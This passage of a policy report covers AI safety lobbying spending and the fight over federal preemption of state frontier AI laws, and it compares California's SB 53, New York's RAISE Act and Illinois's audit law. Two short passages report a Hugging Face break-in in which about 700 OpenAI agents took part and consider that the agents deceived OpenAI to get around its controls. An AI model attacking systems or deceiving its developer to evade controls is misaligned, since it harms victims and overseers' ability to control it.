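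The main risk in adding up lobbying figures is counting payments to outside firms twice. An organisation with its own lobbyists must include these payments in its total expenses, and each firm also reports them as income. Legis1 reports that ARI has spent $2.81 million since April 2024 and separately lists $980,000 for three outside firms, but doesn't explain whether the larger figure includes those firms' own reports. If it does, the true total is about $1.83 million.

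Reports that use Method A also leave out the cost of persuading the public to contact Congress, so their totals would not include the constituent messages that ControlAI helps people send. The tax-based methods can include some of that work, as well as lobbying in the states, so totals from different methods are hard to compare. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying for a client does not count as a lobbyist, so PauseAI US volunteers who visit Washington for a day are largely absent from the data.

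### What the groups and companies spend

The table includes only federal lobbying. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives a rough quarterly average. The OpenAI and Anthropic rows combine half-year figures from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* with third-quarter figures from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta's figure comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

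| Organisation | Period | Reported spending | Average per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Spring 2024 to about the end of 2025 | $1.83 million to $2.81 million | $230,000 to $400,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | January to March 2025 | $77,591 | $77,591 |
| Encode | April to June 2025 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| OpenAI | January to September 2026 | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | January to September 2026 | $5.64 million | $1.88 million |
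| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million | $5.9 million |

Even by the higher estimate of ARI's spending, Meta spent about 15 times as much in one quarter as ARI did in an average quarter. Meta also lobbies on many subjects besides AI, and its report does not break down the spending by subject.

Double counting may also affect the best-known figure for the companies. Project On Government Oversight's total of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026 is higher than the $5.79 million the companies reported, possibly because it also includes the income of outside firms. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different accounting method, but the method cannot change the sum of figures already reported.

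Lobbying spending by AI companies is rising fast. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $2.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. They spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and $3.64 million in the third. Before 2026, OpenAI had never spent more than $1 million in a quarter, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026).

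The companies' reports also list a much wider range of contacts. In the third quarter, OpenAI contacted the White House, the Commerce and State departments and the Small Business Administration as well as Congress. It lobbied on subjects including security tests for its most advanced models and legal protection for sharing information with competitors. Anthropic lobbied on chip exports, children's online safety and the electricity costs of data centres.

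### Access after September 2026

After Coxon's resignation, lawmakers began to press their own leaders. On 15 September, ten House members, including Obernolte and two other Republicans, wrote to Johnson and Jeffries asking them to advance AI legislation quickly. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that the letter drew on an independent review of the Hugging Face incident, which two nonprofits, Redwood Research and METR, had published a few weeks earlier. The review found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part in the attack.

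The new attention did not produce a vote. Johnson cancelled the last day of business before a recess that lasted until after the midterms, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that month that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. He thought Congress could move fastest on disclosure and third-party audits, which both large developers and safety advocates supported.

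On 19 November, Representatives George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is a voluntary group of members that cannot approve bills or issue subpoenas. The new caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and brief members when a serious AI incident happens. It will also connect offices with outside experts and help members who are not on the relevant committees influence AI policy, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026).

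Safety groups can reach interested offices more easily through the caucus than by writing to all 535 congressional offices. AI companies can use it too, since the founders intend to invite developers to the same briefings.

Seven of the AI safety caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers this notable because the White House opposes regulation. The three co-chairs bring the total to 29 members, including eight Republicans. Three of those Republicans represent Utah, where Encode and the Secure AI Project had campaigned for a state law, although there is no evidence that the campaign persuaded them to join.

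Members of the caucus disagree about what Congress should do. Greg Casar and Yassamin Ansari sponsored the superintelligence ban, while Obernolte wants federal law to replace some state rules on AI development. Whitesides called the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one and promised "targeted solutions", an approach that fits ARI's demands better than ControlAI's. House caucuses must re-register in each new Congress, so the founders will need to re-establish this one in January.

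## Fighting over whether federal law should override state AI laws

Members of the new caucus disagree most sharply about preemption, when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Preemption matters even to safety groups that never lobby state governments, because the field has won its main legal victories in the states and a single clause in a federal bill could make those laws unenforceable. Large technology companies are lobbying Congress for such a clause, so lawmakers could offer it to them in return for accepting federal safety rules. Each group therefore has to decide whether to defend the state laws unconditionally or trade them for stronger federal rules.

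### The moratorium, the defence bill and the executive order

The first attempt at preemption offered no federal safety rules in return. In 2025, Senator Ted Cruz pushed for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the Republicans' budget bill. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the Senate's Byrd rule keeps "extraneous" matter out of budget bills. This is probably why the Senate version would have taken federal funding away from states that enforced AI regulations. The text exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so a state could still have used an ordinary consumer-protection law against an AI company. The exemption would not have covered a law written for AI developers, such as the one California passed later that year.

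In a letter, 260 state lawmakers asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans also opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Encode's coalition opposed it too. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium through an amendment proposed by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. It is hard to say how much difference any one safety group made, because the moratorium had so many opponents, some of whom were defending their own power to make laws.

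Cruz said in September that the idea was "not at all dead". On 20 November, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but they had not published the text when *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) appeared four days later. This second attempt also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. The Commerce Department was to list those laws, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Alan Butler, director of the privacy group Electronic Privacy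 Information Center (EPIC), argued in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that an executive order alone could not stop states from regulating.

Despite Butler's legal point, states still faced lawsuits and the loss of money. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's broad AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The suits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's leaders were already considering changes in September 2025. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC's reply that the commission has no such power.

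### The White House framework and the June draft

On 20 March 2026, the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", while leaving states their general laws, their zoning rules and control over their own use of AI. Lennett notes that it also opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. The framework gave little attention to catastrophic risk. According to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, it said only that agencies should understand and plan for possible national security concerns. For safety groups, this was close to the 2025 bargain, because it put state laws on frontier developers at risk without a comparable federal law to replace them.

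Blackburn, who had led the vote against the moratorium, was by then promoting a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creative workers and conservative speech. Some of the 99 senators who voted against the moratorium had evidently objected more to its terms than to preemption itself.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan made the first serious offer to the safety groups on 4 June, when they released their draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support a bill. The draft would have made developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and undergo audits twice a year. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI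 models for three years.

Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft drew no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the state laws would survive, but the statement from Trahan's office makes that unlikely. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), lawyers at DLA Piper also thought that the draft could override all three laws.

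The draft could have overridden many other laws too. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examined the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" and expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice as well as what it says. In one case, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same reasoning, a state rule about chatbots would count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

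Bullock concluded that the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law against building AI to produce child abuse material, and might override Idaho's law on conversational AI. He worried most that it would stop states from passing new laws in response to more capable models in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States had found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. He considered the draft's federal safety rules the best yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

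Before the draft came out, ARI had begun running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but not its preemption clause, saying that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

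Opposition also came from outside the safety groups. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter of 16 June that the industry would use the clause in court to strike down state measures. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu, said the draft could not be a basis for productive talks. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the labour federation AFL-CIO among the critics and two technology trade associations among the supporters.

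### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft. On 23 July, they introduced its rules on catastrophic risk as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Under section 9(b) of U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks
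- audits and other outside checks of that work
- reports to government about safety and security incidents

States would keep general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for their own purchases. These exceptions made the new clause much narrower than the June version. The sponsors also made it permanent by dropping the three-year limit.

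The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the sponsors wanted to override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state could still argue from the bill's wording that a duty it had already imposed was not "new". A developer could reply that states may not "enforce" such duties either, and could cite the summary as evidence of the sponsors' intent.

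A more serious problem is that section 9 applies to anyone who builds an AI model, while the bill's federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a state required makers of diagnostic software to report errors that injured patients, a court might read the clause on "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" as blocking that rule, even though the bill would put no federal rule in its place. The state could respond that the clause has the heading "Frontier AI incident reporting". Carson warned in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that courts might apply the clause to laws protecting patients and consumers.

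Illinois has the most distinctive rule to lose because it requires third-party audits, while California and New York do not. Its audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors must have "demonstrated competence". The FRONTIER Act would require an annual audit in very similar language, and would bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the expected benefits of their models outweighed the remaining catastrophic risk.

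On paper, the federal audits would be better than Illinois's, but they would start later. The bill would ban state rules as soon as it became law, so Illinois could not enforce its own audit rule while the federal system was being set up. Developers would have up to a year to hire their first auditor, the Commerce Department would have 180 days just to write the rules for licensing verifiers, and Carson expected the market for verifiers to take years to develop. If the federal audits turned out badly, Illinois still could not enforce its own rule, although its attorney general could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

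### Who would accept preemption for a strong federal law

Trahan's office published praise for the bill from nine organisations in *What They’re Saying*. Several of them also wanted changes.

| Organisation | What its representative said |
|---|---|
| Institute for Law & AI | The best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though with some flaws |
| Fathom | Competing private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules |
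| Alliance for a Better Future | Reporting duties and emergency powers cover the systems that need them |
| Secure AI Now | The strongest federal bill so far, but not perfect |
| AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute | State laws should stay in force until their federal replacements are ready |
| Encode | Much better than the draft, with important issues remaining |
| Carnegie Endowment | Federal audits would show how developers use their models internally |
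| Foundation for American Innovation | Oversight is limited to the few companies at the frontier |
| Canary Institute for AI Policy | The sponsors closed gaps and tightened deadlines unusually fast |

The Carnegie Endowment comment came from Anton Leicht, a fellow there. The bill would also create steady demand for work in the verification institute's field.

In July, Bullock had said it would be reasonable to give up state laws on catastrophic risk if Congress replaced them with strong federal laws on the same subjects. Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed auditing rules, and it lets companies choose and pay their auditors, so he expected auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. A federal department could set stricter rules and withdraw an auditor's licence. It would need years to build expertise, so he wanted that work to begin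 before an emergency.

This is a good reason to want a federal law, but it doesn't explain why that law must override state laws. The federal government could train its own experts while Illinois continued its audits. The bill needs preemption to win Republican and industry support, and whether that concession is worthwhile depends partly on who would run the federal system. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license the verifiers and decide whether to halt a dangerous model. Bullock himself noted that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

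ARI acknowledged that the July bill had fixed some problems, but it still wanted major changes. It objected to the timing and permanence of preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. It also objected to letting developers decide for themselves, at least initially, whether a risky model's benefits justified its release.

Encode was more complimentary in July, but its position turned out to be close to ARI's. Both signed the September letter to Senate leaders, as did the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Secure AI Project. By then, all five were publicly asking for a federal law that let states go further. The letter doesn't show whether they would reject a strong bill with preemption if no other bill had enough votes.

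Steinhauser's statement that a national standard should protect as much as it preempts suggests that the Alliance for Secure AI might accept some compromises. The Alliance was not among the nine organisations, but neither were many others. ControlAI, MIRI and PauseAI US probably have less at stake in the choice between state and federal audits, because they want a ban or a treaty, which no state can provide.

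### The industry case for one national rule

The companies mainly argue that fifty different sets of rules would slow AI development without making it much safer. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. At a debate on 1 December, he said that states could define AI products differently and leave developers unsure which rules applied. He cited some online safety laws, which require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information needed to do so. Small businesses would find such conflicts hardest to manage, and some might stop offering services in states where compliance was difficult, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

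At a discussion in May, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that the patchwork of state AI laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time for American competitiveness. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, said that delay also makes preemption harder, because every new state law gives Congress more to override (*AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

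In November 2025, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that saving, some $561 billion, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). No independent body has produced the figure, and it holds only if state laws are delaying businesses' use of AI and faster use would make the economy, and therefore tax receipts, grow as much as CCIA assumes.

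The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, from hiring rules to deepfake bans, so it is of little use for judging section 9(b), which deals with only three kinds of duty. Wagener counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but states enacted only 131 (about 12%).

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that few states were considering rules for AI developers, and that those rules mostly concerned transparency. No state was close to setting national policy by itself. Carnegie saw a case for federal law on AI model development, which is a national industry, but thought overriding every kind of state AI law was probably unnecessary.

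States have become more active since then, but frontier developers still face only a small patchwork of state laws. According to Bullock, the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, so a company could probably satisfy all three with largely the same document. The industry's argument is stronger for laws on chatbots, hiring and privacy, where states differ more, but the FRONTIER Act would not override most of those laws.

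Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote his state's bill on frontier developers, accepts part of the companies' argument. At the December debate, he said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. But he opposed the three-year freeze, telling the audience that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and had signed the June letter against it.

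### Trahan's floor

On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released an outline that replaces section 9(b) with floor preemption. This means the federal law would override weaker state laws on the same subjects but leave more protective ones in force.

Federal law might still override Illinois's current audit rule. The federal requirement is worded similarly but adds a clear ban on financial ties between developers and auditors, so a court could easily find the state rule weaker. Illinois could then pass and keep a stricter rule, such as one requiring audits every six months, which the July text would not have allowed. The change therefore protects future state laws most, and Bullock had worried more about losing those than existing ones.

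Trahan has not released the full text, and the effect on state laws largely depends on how courts would compare them with the federal law. For example, a state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but set looser standards for auditors. If courts compared whole statutes, they might override the entire state law because of its looser auditor standards. If they compared individual duties, the state could keep its more frequent audits while the federal standards governed who conducted them.

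A federal floor would give the safety groups what they requested in September, but it would give the companies much less, because a developer that operates nationwide would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Schruers said at the December debate that preemption was not an aim in itself and that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach", which a floor would not guarantee. Butler answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have a common standard, and courts could settle any direct conflicts between federal and state law as usual.

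Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, which also include disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. A Democratic House could pass the bill without him. In June, when Republicans still controlled both chambers, Jung argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that they could not override state laws without Democratic support. In January, Trahan will need Republican votes in the Senate to pass a federal law that leaves the stricter state laws in place.

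## Passing AI safety laws in the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed the frontier safety laws that Congress may override. A campaign for such a law usually starts with a legislator willing to introduce the bill and an advocate with a draft ready. The advocates register lobbyists, persuade other organisations to write letters of support and accept amendments that might reduce opposition. Then they need the governor's signature, which has proved harder to get than legislators' votes.

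In California, the legislature's official papers name the outside groups that sponsor a bill. The California Senate Rules Committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's "source" and prints pages of their coalition's letter, so a senator who read only the analysis would still have seen the sponsors' arguments at length.

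A provision that has little to do with catastrophic risk can bring in partners who would not campaign about that risk. Economic Security California Action is not an AI safety group, but its director, Teri Olle, promoted CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, as an alternative to resources that only "a tiny handful of wealthy tech companies" enjoy (Encode AI, 2025). The University of California, the preferred home for the cluster, also supported the bill.

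### SB 1047 and the veto

California state senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund sponsored it. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model, hire an outside auditor and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that run large computing clusters would have had to check whether their customers meant to train such a model. The state Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

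The same committee's later paper, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), explains that a developer whose model caused death, damage or an imminent threat to public safety could have owed a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for a repeat offence. Because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been more than $10 million.

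Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, in a letter of 23 July to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee (*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Wiener made major concessions on 15 August, dropping the criminal penalty for perjury, changing the legal standard for developers and giving up a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. The campaign's own summary, *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, adds that the bill no longer listed deleting a model or shutting it down completely among the remedies. Wiener said he had "addressed core concerns from industry leaders" and accommodated open-source developers, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

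Those changes were meant for companies and programmers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought it put strict rules on even the simplest uses of a large model, whether or not the model was used for risky decisions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

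A veto message may leave out a governor's political reasons. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, also covers only the largest models, and its heaviest duties fall only on companies with high revenue. The focus on size is therefore very unlikely to have been his decisive objection. The two bills differed more in how much they required of the companies.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, the three sponsors of SB 1047, responded to its veto the same day. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback and said supporters would keep working on AI safety legislation.

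### Rebuilding the bill around the governor's report

Wiener returned in 2025 with a much smaller bill, SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The April version did little more than protect whistleblowers at large AI developers and set up a group to plan CalCompute. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records no timely opposition to the bill. The Senate passed it in May by 37 votes to 0.

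SB 53's most important requirements were added after that vote. The working group that Newsom had appointed after his veto reported in June. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. On 9 July, Wiener announced amendments that would require published safety plans, risk evaluations and reports of serious incidents. Encode presented them as turning the working group's advice and the companies' own voluntary promises into law. The timing was also good, because the US Senate had removed the proposed ban on state AI laws eight days earlier.

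In their letter, the sponsors matched the bill to the experts' report almost clause by clause, from publishing safety practices to protecting whistleblowers. This made a second veto awkward, since Newsom would have had to reject advice he had asked for. The sponsors may not have planned this from the start. They might have begun with a modest bill because they thought it was all they could get, then expanded it when the report made that possible.

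On 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill further by proposing annual third-party audits, starting only in 2030 to give a very young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also wanted developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. Unlike SB 1047, the bill would not have required them to have that ability.

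The broad coalition behind SB 53 included the state's main labour federation, a service workers' union, several parents' groups, the California Democratic Party and the Future of Life Institute. The length of a list of supporters is a poor measure of support, however, because the same group can appear more than once. One committee's list has separate entries for "Encode", "Encode Ai Corporation" and "Encode Justice".

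### What SB 53's sponsors gave up

In early September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators weakened many parts of the bill. The table compares the summer version with the law in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | Summer version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Annual outside audits | From 2030 | None |
| Annual revenue at which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
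| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Power to change which companies count as large developers | Attorney general | Legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summary to a state office |
| Whistleblowers protected | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| Outsider gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) | Reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
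| Developer loses control of a model | Reportable after death, injury or property damage | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the law stricter. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed protections for contractors, so the law does not cover outside auditors or people hired to test a model for dangerous behaviour.

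The narrower definition of an incident could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. If the break-in injured nobody, it would not count as a loss of control under the signed law. Under the summer version, OpenAI might have had to report it if it damaged someone's property. California could still argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. It would then have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

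Even after these concessions, the main trade associations opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it again. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the technology trade group TechNet thanked him for the improvements but wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They thought a $1 million penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted more flexibility on the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, because a company might not know all the facts by then. The committee cautioned that some groups had not had time to update their positions, because the amendments had come out only the week before.

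The associations also complained that SB 53 would largely exempt small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The governor's experts had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million had just exempted more companies from the full duties. Wiener could not both spare smaller companies and satisfy critics who wanted the law to cover every powerful model.

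The concessions probably did more to win over Newsom and Anthropic. Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the bill's list of supporters, contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic already published a safety framework, as did several of its competitors, so the new duties would add little to what it already did. It also feared that companies under competitive pressure might cut back on safety and disclosure, which a legal requirement would make harder for all of them.

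People who want stronger laws base their main criticism on this support. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to do what they had already promised, and the industry's objections shaped the final text. The sponsors could reply that companies can abandon a voluntary promise at any time, but under SB 53 they can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks. That is an improvement, but the penalty is small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue.

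Enforcement will also depend on the state budget. California's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and told legislators that it could not absorb the cost.

SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored this law overriding local governments, even though they wanted Congress to leave states free to go further than federal law. The two positions are compatible, since SB 53 has some substance and there were hardly any local rules for it to replace. But supporters of federal preemption offer the states a similar bargain.

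Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), and the state's first public summary of reported incidents is due a year later.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, and Bores, like Wiener, later ran for Congress. The bill had more in common with SB 1047 than with SB 53. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), and it barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Its maximum penalties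 were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train.

A New York governor can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. She signs the original, and legislative leaders promise to pass a second bill, known as a chapter amendment, with the changes she wants. No formal rule makes the legislature keep that promise, but no legislature has broken it. Governor Kathy Hochul has used this method for about one bill in seven, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025).

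Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed the chapter amendment to the act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

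New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) amended the RAISE Act by repealing its main text and replacing it with one that closely follows SB 53. The bill removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. It also replaced the test based on computing costs with a revenue test, which narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The original law would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it, but the new one takes effect on 1 January 2027.

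New York's law is still stricter than California's in some respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that several important provisions survived the talks. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, will receive the reports. The office can write regulations and consider additional reporting duties, so New York may be able to tighten parts of its law without another vote in the legislature. California's attorney general lost a similar power in the September amendments.

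The final text of the New York law does not require audits, though accounts of the law disagree on this. It requires a large developer only to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so a developer could apparently comply by saying that it uses none. The final text also has no whistleblower section, although an earlier version of the bill protected employees and contractors.

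Even specialists have confused the versions of New York's law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having a threshold of 100 deaths or injuries and requiring that a model cost more than $100 million in computing. The final law has a threshold of 50, as California's does, and no cost requirement.

### Illinois and the return of audits

By early 2026, Illinois legislators could choose between different approaches to AI safety law. Senator Mary Edly-Allen's *SB3312* (2026) closely resembled SB 53 and even included a public computing cluster, called ILCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's *HB4705* covered large chatbot providers as well as frontier developers. It combined a public safety plan with a child protection plan and provided for third-party audits.

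SB 315 was the bill that became law. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026), a Senate amendment replaced the bill's entire text, and both chambers had approved it by 29 May, eight days after the first Senate vote. It has the same title as Edly-Allen's earlier bill but omits the computing cluster, and it requires audits, as Didech's bill did. Edly-Allen called it a bipartisan law in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) summarises its main duties in neutral terms.

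Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He complained that Congress and the president had failed to pass a similar law because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Pritzker clearly wanted this law, whereas Newsom had vetoed one bill and Hochul had demanded that legislators rewrite another.

#### How the audits will work

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

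The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor writes a signed report that states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any important failures, assesses the developer's internal controls and describes the methods used. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

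Critics of compulsory audits worry that the results will be subjective. The act tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but frontier AI lacks the long-established standards that accountants have. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a company's testing was thorough enough to count as substantial compliance. California's legislators thought the auditing industry would need until 2030 to be ready, but Illinois has given it until 2028.

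The auditor mainly has to check whether the company published the required documents and followed its own framework, not whether a model is safe, so the objection is weaker than it first appears. If the company promised in its framework to run a particular test before each release, an auditor can find out whether it did.

Limiting the audits' scope makes them more objective but less useful, because a company with a weak framework could pass every year. The audits therefore fill only one of the gaps that Americans for Responsible Innovation found in SB 53.

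#### Why the companies and their trade association disagreed

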